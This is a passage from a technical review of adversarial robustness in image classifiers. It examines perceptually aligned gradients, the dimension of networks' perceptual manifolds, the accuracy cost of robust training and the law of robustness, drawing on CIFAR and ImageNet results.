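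This geometric explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results. One arbitrary photograph of a frog represents frogs in general poorly, but one-image targets gave almost the same l2 robustness as class means. The explanation also fits a toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues, with data clustered along a line in the plane. The nearest-neighbour targets run along this line, so the objective discourages any slope across it. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to 75.5%. Ganz and colleagues describe alignment in this example as faithfulness to the data manifold.

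Neither they nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report the length of the gradients in their aligned networks, so readers can't tell how much of the robustness came with gradients that were shorter relative to the margins.

There is better evidence for the reverse, that making a classifier's input gradients small also makes them recognisable. The edge correlations above are identical for the gradient penalty and for adversarial training, although Ganz and colleagues write that earlier gradient penalties did not produce perceptual alignment. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already found something similar on CIFAR-100. They generated images by starting from noise and following the score gradient of a chosen class, then ran a separate classifier on the results. It classified 59.5% of the images from an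 ordinary network as the chosen class, and 80.1% of those from a network trained with a gradient penalty.

Srinivas and Fleuret had expected a different method to do best. They treat each score as the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, and train its gradient to match the density gradient of real images in that class. This method, called score matching, reached 72.8%. Its objective is the average of

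sum of the score's second derivatives + ½ × ‖score gradient‖²,

so it also contains a penalty on gradient length. When they trained a network to make the second derivatives large instead, the figure fell to 16.4% and the gradients became the noisiest of all. That network still classified 74.9% of test images correctly, more than the 72.2% of the score-matched network. A recognisable gradient therefore says little about accuracy.

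### Aligned gradients with little robustness

A little robust training is enough to produce recognisable gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with several perturbation budgets and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

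| Training budget | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Even with a budget of 1/255, the gradients followed the object in the image, and a large perturbation tended to turn the picture into another class, such as a cat into a dog. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes such weakly trained networks as having "little to no robustness". That is true at 8/255, but at 4/255 the network in the second row is far more robust than an ordinary one. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore show that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness at the usual attack size, but not that the gradients can appear without any robustness.

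Stronger adversarial training can make the gradients less useful. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks that had not been trained on locations to find birds in photographs. An ordinary network located 60.4% of the birds, one adversarially trained with small perturbations located 77.9%, and one trained with perturbations up to four times as large located 69.9%. This resembles the excessive robustness that Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju describe, in which, after rising, the similarity between the model's gradients and the density gradient falls.

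A defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions is a clearer counterexample. Its gradients are highly recognisable, and its designers offered this as a sign of robustness. Results from AutoAttack seemed to support them, with robust accuracies of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that stronger tests reduced these to about 11% and 14% respectively. These figures come from 100 test images per data set, but the drops are much too large to be due to chance. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but low robustness. Recognisable gradients are therefore unreliable as a test for gradient masking.

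Privacy research also distinguishes robustness from gradient alignment. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, robustness was a considerably better predictor than gradient alignment of how much an attacker could reconstruct of a network's training images.

Score gradients are especially easy to change without affecting robustness, because adding the same function of the input to every class score alters the gradients but not the decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore conclude that a single score gradient is meaningless on its own. Because the edge experiment uses the same target for every class, a network could in principle satisfy the objective almost perfectly by adding one steep function of the edges to all its scores, and stay as fragile as before.

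The measurements suggest that the edge-trained network did this to some extent. The manipulation does not affect the loss gradient, and in the edge-trained network the loss gradient's correlation with edges was only 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the saliency map. In the adversarially trained network, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.56. But the edge-trained network became fairly robust, so it cannot have relied on the loophole alone.

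Adding a fine ripple to a classifier's outputs can also change the loss gradient. Mathematically, then, recognisable gradients at the data are neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Any causal effect they have on robustness must come from how training shapes real networks.

### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues trace both fragility and poor alignment with people to a property of the whole input space. For each class *c*, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images *x* with

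*p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9,

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to the class. They sampled this set as follows:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image along the gradient of log *p*(*c* | *x*).
3. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

To estimate the dimension of the set, they computed the participation ratio of the samples,

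(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

taking the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *k*. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images of one class, it was about 10. An estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

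They use an ellipsoid to explain why a high dimension should make a network fragile. Let a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre stand for the set, in a space of *D* dimensions. Two random images differ by an average of 1/6 in the square of each coordinate. A point cannot get closer to the ellipsoid in the *D* − *d* directions that the ellipsoid lacks, while in the other *d* directions the size of the ellipsoid covers some of the distance. The expected squared distance is approximately

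(*D* − *d*)/6 + max( 0, √(*d*/6) − *R* )²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With *D* at 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

This gives the right trend, but the distance is too large. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of 7.1, which is 14 times the usual l2 budget and four times the largest l2 change that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The ellipsoid argument therefore does not explain why perturbations within the usual budgets succeed.

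As robust accuracy rose across 18 published CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell and random images lay further from the set. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still roughly 25 times that of natural images. The same trends appeared on ImageNet, where the ratio for an ordinary ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

### What the dimension measures

The set of images with a probability above 0.9 has dimension 3,072 for every network, because all images close enough to one in the set are also in it. The participation ratio instead measures how the samples spread out, which depends on where sampling starts and when it stops.

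The samples start as pure noise, and a million samples of noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the same as for the ordinary network. Sampling stops as soon as the network classifies the images with confidence. In a fragile network this takes only a small change, so the samples remain almost pure noise. In a robust network the images have to move further and pick up common structure, which lowers the ratio. The link between dimension and distance is therefore partly built into the method. Since a robust network's predictions are by definition hard to change, the link between dimension and robust accuracy may be partly built in too. Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances starting from natural images, and these correlated strongly with the distances from noise, but this does not make the dimension an independent quantity.

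The threshold of 0.9 also excludes many ordinary photographs of a class from its supposed perceptual manifold, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%. Dividing all the scores by a constant would change which images meet the threshold, and probably the manifold's measured dimension, without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

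Samples from most of the networks looked like noise to people, including those from a network with 43.2% robust accuracy. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for a few classes. For a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140. The main directions of variation among the samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Santurkar and colleagues had obtained recognisable images from less robust networks, but they started from the colours of the class and kept following the gradient for sixty steps. So a robust network's gradients can lead towards recognisable images even though the network is already confident about unrecognisable ones.

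### Separating cause from correlation

The comparison of 18 networks is correlational. Their designers changed the training method, the architecture and the amount of data together, and none of them set out to reduce the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that reducing the dimension is a prerequisite for robustness. Testing this would require penalising the spread of the samples directly, while holding the margins, gradient lengths and curvature near the data fixed, and measuring whether robust accuracy improved.

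The alignment experiments are stronger evidence because they intervene on the gradients, but they lack a control with unrecognisable targets. Ganz and colleagues' one-image method could provide one with a small change, replacing each class's photograph with a fixed noise pattern of the same contrast. If the networks became equally robust at the same accuracy, a consistent direction would be enough, whether or not people could recognise it. If photographs worked much better, the next step would be to compare networks with equal margins, gradient lengths and curvature. These would need to be measured on differences between scores, so that a function common to all the scores could not distort the result. Recognisable gradients would be shown to contribute something of their own only if the advantage remained in this comparison.

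## Does smoothness cost accuracy?

Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images than ordinary ones do. Some researchers think part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, while others blame too little training data, networks that are too small, or poor training methods. A small Lipschitz constant cannot reduce accuracy by itself, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any prediction. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier loses accuracy when its margins must be large relative to the slope of its scores near the images.

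### The size of the cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinary networks, using published accuracies on unperturbed images. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The last two columns of the table give the average difference in percentage points. The first includes baselines from similar architectures, and the second uses only baselines from exactly the same architecture.

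| Images and attack | Robust networks | Mean accuracy, unperturbed (%) | Difference, same or similar architecture | Difference, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | −17.5 | −14.0 |

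The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust network there classifies 75.13% of unperturbed images correctly, and Bunzel gives its gap as 20.21 points. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel uses for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of a related design reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points.

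Other choices make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. RobustBench notes that the network by Wang and colleagues, now first on CIFAR-100, trained on 50 million generated images, whereas the ordinary baselines trained without any. A few robust networks beat their baselines by at most 0.4 points, but on CIFAR-10 this happened only with substitute architectures.

Bunzel names a CIFAR-10 network by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) as the most robust, with 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Their method takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses variation in its features around their means. Better attacks have since lowered the network's robust accuracy to 73.10%. In April 2026, RobustBench therefore ranked a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity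 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June. On CIFAR-100, Amini and colleagues' method seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the gain was due to gradient masking, and an attack that approximates the added operation's gradient reduced the accuracy to 42.25%.

The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 was 7.9 points less accurate than an ordinary one and classified 45.8% of the images correctly under attack. The current leader in robustness is 2.3 points below the 96.0% accuracy that Bunzel lists for an ordinary wide residual network, though the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. Accuracy and robustness have risen together, so the early networks were not at an inherent limit. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training images, which also help ordinary networks.

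### The argument that the cost is inherent

According to the robust-features account, a robust classifier has to ignore predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If nothing else in the image carries the same information, ignoring those patterns lowers accuracy, no matter how well the classifier is trained. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy falls from almost 100% to 95%. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks use such patterns in photographs, but they did not show that more robust patterns could never replace them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites these two papers to explain the trade-off.

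The distance between images of different classes sets a firmer limit. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 10/255 in every pixel value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn either one into the picture halfway between them by changing each pixel value by at most 5/255. The classifier gives that halfway picture a single label, so it fails on the cat or on the dog. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the same limit in terms of slope, saying that a classifier that fits two nearby training images of different classes must have a large Lipschitz constant near them. If such pairs were common, robustness would unavoidably reduce accuracy.

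### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

| Images | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Usual attack budget |
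|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the attack budget, so an attacker cannot make any of these pairs coincide.

Yang and colleagues then proved that classes this far apart allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let *r* be half the smallest distance between two classes. The score of class *i* at an image *x* is

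(distance from *x* to the nearest image of class *i*) / *r*,

and the classifier chooses the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving *x* by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that amount. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*r*.
2. At an image of class *y*, the score of *y* is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
3. A perturbation smaller than *r* raises the score of *y* by less than 1 and lowers the others by less than 1, so *y* still has the lowest score.

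For CIFAR-10, *r* is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, which is more than three times the usual budget.

This classifier, like the similar function of Huster and colleagues, is of no practical use because it has to know every image of every class in advance. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule that can be wrong about new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove anything about all possible images. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the paper, one reviewer called the theoretical results "fairly restrictive" because they assume perfectly separable classes.

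The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues show that separation between classes in a finite sample does not prove that a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new points. Each of the 10,000 weak features has noise with a standard deviation of one, so in a sample of 50,000 points, even the closest two points from opposite classes will typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 50 times the attack budget of 0.08. The classes are extremely well separated by the measurement in the table, and the construction would classify the whole sample correctly and robustly. But no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new points, because the attack moves the weak features of one class to where those of the other class normally lie.

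Yang and colleagues object that this model is unrealistic because its Gaussian noise is unbounded, which makes the classes overlap, and because the attack has to be at least as large as the distance between the class means on a weak feature. Both points are correct, but photographs could have a similar overlap that distances between sampled images would not reveal. The measurements therefore rule out an inherent loss of accuracy on the benchmark images themselves, but not on new images.

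They also trained networks on the training and test images together. The CIFAR-10 network, a wide residual network with about 56 million weights, then classified 100% of the images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. This means that a standard network is large enough to fit all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images robustly, but it isn't evidence about new images.

### Robust on the training images, fragile on new ones

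The same kind of network did much worse without access to the test images. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a ten-step PGD attack of size 0.031. The last column gives the steepest change in the outputs that a search found within the attack budget, averaged over the test images.

| Training method | Training images | Test images | Training images, attacked | Test images, attacked | Local Lipschitz estimate |
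|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9 | 80.7 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 29 |
| Adversarial | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 | 26 |
| TRADES | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 13 |

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs from those for the original image, produced the smoothest networks. The gradient penalty gave almost the same Lipschitz estimate as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy. A network with a low Lipschitz estimate can still have low robust accuracy if its margins are also small.

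The adversarially trained network withstands the attack on 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. It is therefore large enough to be robust on the images it has seen, but much of this robustness does not carry over to new ones. Its accuracy without an attack also drops by 16 points between training and test images, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

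Adding dropout to improve generalisation raised the accuracy of a TRADES network on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% on unperturbed test images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The ordinary network with dropout was still 2.6 points more accurate on unperturbed images, at 96.7%. Dropout narrowed the TRADES network's gap between training and test accuracy under attack by 25 points, but 17 of these came from lower training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES under attack by up to four points but did not help adversarial training.

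Training on correctly labelled extra examples can increase the error on ordinary test data even when a perfect robust predictor exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved this for linear regression. For example, suppose the true weights of two inputs are 5 and 1, and both inputs are zero throughout the original training data. If regression chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, it sets both to zero. Adding one example in which both inputs equal 1, with the correct target of 6, changes the weights to 3 and 3. The first weight's error falls from 5 to 2, but the second's rises from 1 to 2. If the second input varies much more than the first in the test data, the predictions get worse.

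In this example, the loss of accuracy comes from having too little training data, since enough varied data would determine both weights. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used an ordinary network to label additional images and trained the robust network on those as well. On CIFAR-10, this reduced both ordinary and robust error for several kinds of adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is very important.

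In theory, robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites a 2018 result for a mixture of Gaussian classes under l-infinity attacks, where robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of input values. For 3,072 values, that square root is about 55.

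### The law of robustness

The size of a network can also limit how smooth it is. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with *p* adjustable parameters that fit *n* training examples, each with *d* input values. The labels contain random noise of variance *σ*². If the function's average squared error on the training examples is at most *σ*² − *ε*, it must have fitted some of the noise. Its l2 Lipschitz constant *L* is then, with high probability, at least of the order of

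(*ε*/*σ*) × √(*nd*/*p*),

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The noise variance *σ*² is greater than zero.
- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Precisely, the chance that its value differs from its average by *t* or more is at most 2 exp(−*dt*²/(2*cL*²)) for some constant *c*.

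Gaussian data satisfy isoperimetry, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random, either +1 or −1:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L*. Because its values cluster around their average, it cannot often equal both +1 and −1. One of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²).
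2. About half of the labels require the rare value, so the chance that the function fits all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).
3. Among *N* functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most *N* times as large.
4. If parameters matter only up to a limited precision, *p* of them describe about e^*p* different functions, ignoring logarithms.
5. A fit is therefore likely only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which means that *L* is at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

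The CIFAR-10 training set has *n* = 50,000 examples of dimension *d* = 3,072. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 55 with 50,000 parameters, one per example. The minimum falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

About that many parameters are also enough. If the inputs are at least 1 apart, a function can fit the data with a smooth bump at each training point, as high as that point's label. Storing the points and labels takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, and the function's slope does not grow with *n* or *d*.

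Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks, a comparison they call highly speculative. They assume that MNIST images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, and the law then gives a minimum of one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at some 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million.

Bubeck and Sellke predict that a good robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The prediction assumes that ImageNet has an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to roughly 0.6 billion parameters. The law therefore gives no usable target for ImageNet until someone measures the relevant dimension.

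### Extensions of the law in 2026

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a two-layer network with *m* hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(*n*/*m*) to fit *n* noisy labels, however large its weights. Bubeck and Sellke's proof covers only networks with bounded weights, because networks with unlimited weights cannot be approximated by a finite list of parameter settings. The law is false for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

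*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture for ReLUs and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof replaces the weights with the kinks they produce. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface. At almost any point on that surface, all the other units are locally linear, so they cannot cancel the bend. If the function has Lipschitz constant *L*, its slope can change by at most 2*L* at a kink, whatever the weights are. A finite list of functions can then approximate all the functions with a given *L*, so the counting argument works again.

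The result covers Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions. The question remains open in most cases for smooth activations. Two smooth units with huge, nearly opposite weights can add up to a function that changes slowly, and the sum has no kink from which to infer the size of the weights.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens the isoperimetry assumption, which requires Gaussian-type tails, where large deviations are extremely rare. Peter allows exponential tails, as in the Laplace distribution. The bound keeps its form as long as the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that point, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls faster, like *n*√*d*/*p*, and Peter gives an example in which such a loss occurs.

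This affects the law's best-known consequence, the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of about 1. With exponential tails, the general guarantee requires only *n*√*d* parameters instead of *nd*, or 2.8 million instead of 154 million at the size of CIFAR-10, again ignoring constants.

Peter's main application is to log-concave data, whose probability density has a concave logarithm. For suitably scaled data of this kind, earlier results gave a bound weaker by a factor of √(log *d*), about 2.8 for CIFAR-10. A 2026 proof by Bizeul and colleagues of the KLS conjecture, a problem in high-dimensional geometry, removes this factor. Photographs as a whole do not fit this assumption. A log-concave density at the midpoint of two images is at least the geometric mean of its values at those images, but a half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph is far less likely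 to be a photograph than either original.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the assumption for inputs within a bounded region, but its bound, of order √(*n*/*p*), lacks the factor *d*. For a network with more parameters than training examples, that bound is below 1. The requirement of *nd* parameters therefore depends on how the data are distributed.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling the scores does not change. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noise in its training labels has an average distance of at most the order of √(*p*/(*nd*)), apart from a small term that depends on the dimension. This version covers finite families of classifiers, with *p* as the logarithm of their number. In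 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger estimated distances and better test accuracy.

### What the law does not show

The law relates smoothness to the fit on noisy training labels, but a network can be accurate on new images without that fit. For squared error, the best prediction is the average label at each input, which leaves out the noise. In Nakkiran's task with nearly black and nearly white images, for example, the network was robust until training made it fit the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before a network fits the noise could avoid the law's conclusion.

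If the labels contain no noise, the law does not apply, and a small network could be both smooth and perfectly accurate. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating difficult images in a clean data set as noise, but have no theorem for this. They also hope that a version of the law holds for l-infinity perturbations, the usual kind in tests on images.

The law also concerns the global Lipschitz constant, which Liang and Huang proved can be arbitrarily large even in a perfectly robust network. Von Berg and colleagues' classifier-based version avoids this problem, but it limits only the average distance to the decision boundary, not the share of images that lie within a given perturbation budget of it.

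The proved constants are also tiny. In Peter's explicit version, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most √(*nd*/*p*)/512 for Gaussian data. With 50,000 examples and 50,000 parameters, this is at most 0.11. Any function that fits labels of +1 and −1 at typical Gaussian points, which are about 1.4 apart, has a constant of at least 1.4. At this size, the law shows how smoothness scales with the number of parameters but not how smooth a particular network is.

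Finally, having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of model stays fragile at every size, while another becomes robust at about *nd* parameters.

Even a smooth fit may not generalise. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth function that fits noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random and the remaining labels are all the same, the noise variance is 0.19. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 that fits every training label has a squared error of at most 0.01 on the training data under perturbations of size 0.1. On new data, no function can have an average squared error below 0.19, with or without an attack.

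### Data, model size, training method or principle

Accuracy under attack on the training images is the most direct test of whether a network is too small. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.5% with adversarial training, and 99.99% when the test images were included in training, so these networks were large enough to fit the data robustly. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even networks with more parameters than training examples may be too small, because adversarial training smooths them so strongly. Both can be true if larger networks generalise better for reasons other than fitting the training images. To test this, researchers would have to enlarge the network while keeping its robust training accuracy the same.

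If robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones because of a shortage of data, they should be much more accurate under attack on training images than on test images. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks should also shrink as the number of images grows, with the network and training method unchanged. Results on CIFAR-10 fit the first prediction well, and the gains from additional unlabelled images fit the second. However, most published comparisons don't include an ordinary network trained on the same additional images. Without that control, extra data can appear to close the gap when it has only improved the robust network.

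If the training method is at fault, a different method should improve accuracy both on unperturbed images and under attack, with the same network and data. The evidence on TRADES is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that a moderate version of it beat adversarial training both on unperturbed images (85.6% vs. 83.5%) and under attack (46.6% vs. 43.5%). But *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* lists figures in which TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 55.4% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.3% to 84.0%. In the second comparison, the method may only have exchanged one kind of accuracy for the other.

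For large enough attacks, some loss of accuracy is certainly unavoidable. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can only guess. It is an open question whether some loss is already unavoidable at 8/255. Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible robust classifier would be on such photographs.

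An image generator with known class probabilities would make the question easier to answer. Researchers could draw as many images as they needed and calculate the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier. They could then train ordinary and robust networks on the same growing sets of images, with several network sizes and training methods. If the difference in accuracy on unperturbed images approached zero while robust accuracy approached the same level, the loss of accuracy at that perturbation budget would come from limited resources or poor training. A difference that stopped shrinking would suggest an inherent loss, but proving one would require an upper bound on the accuracy of any robust classifier on the generator's images.
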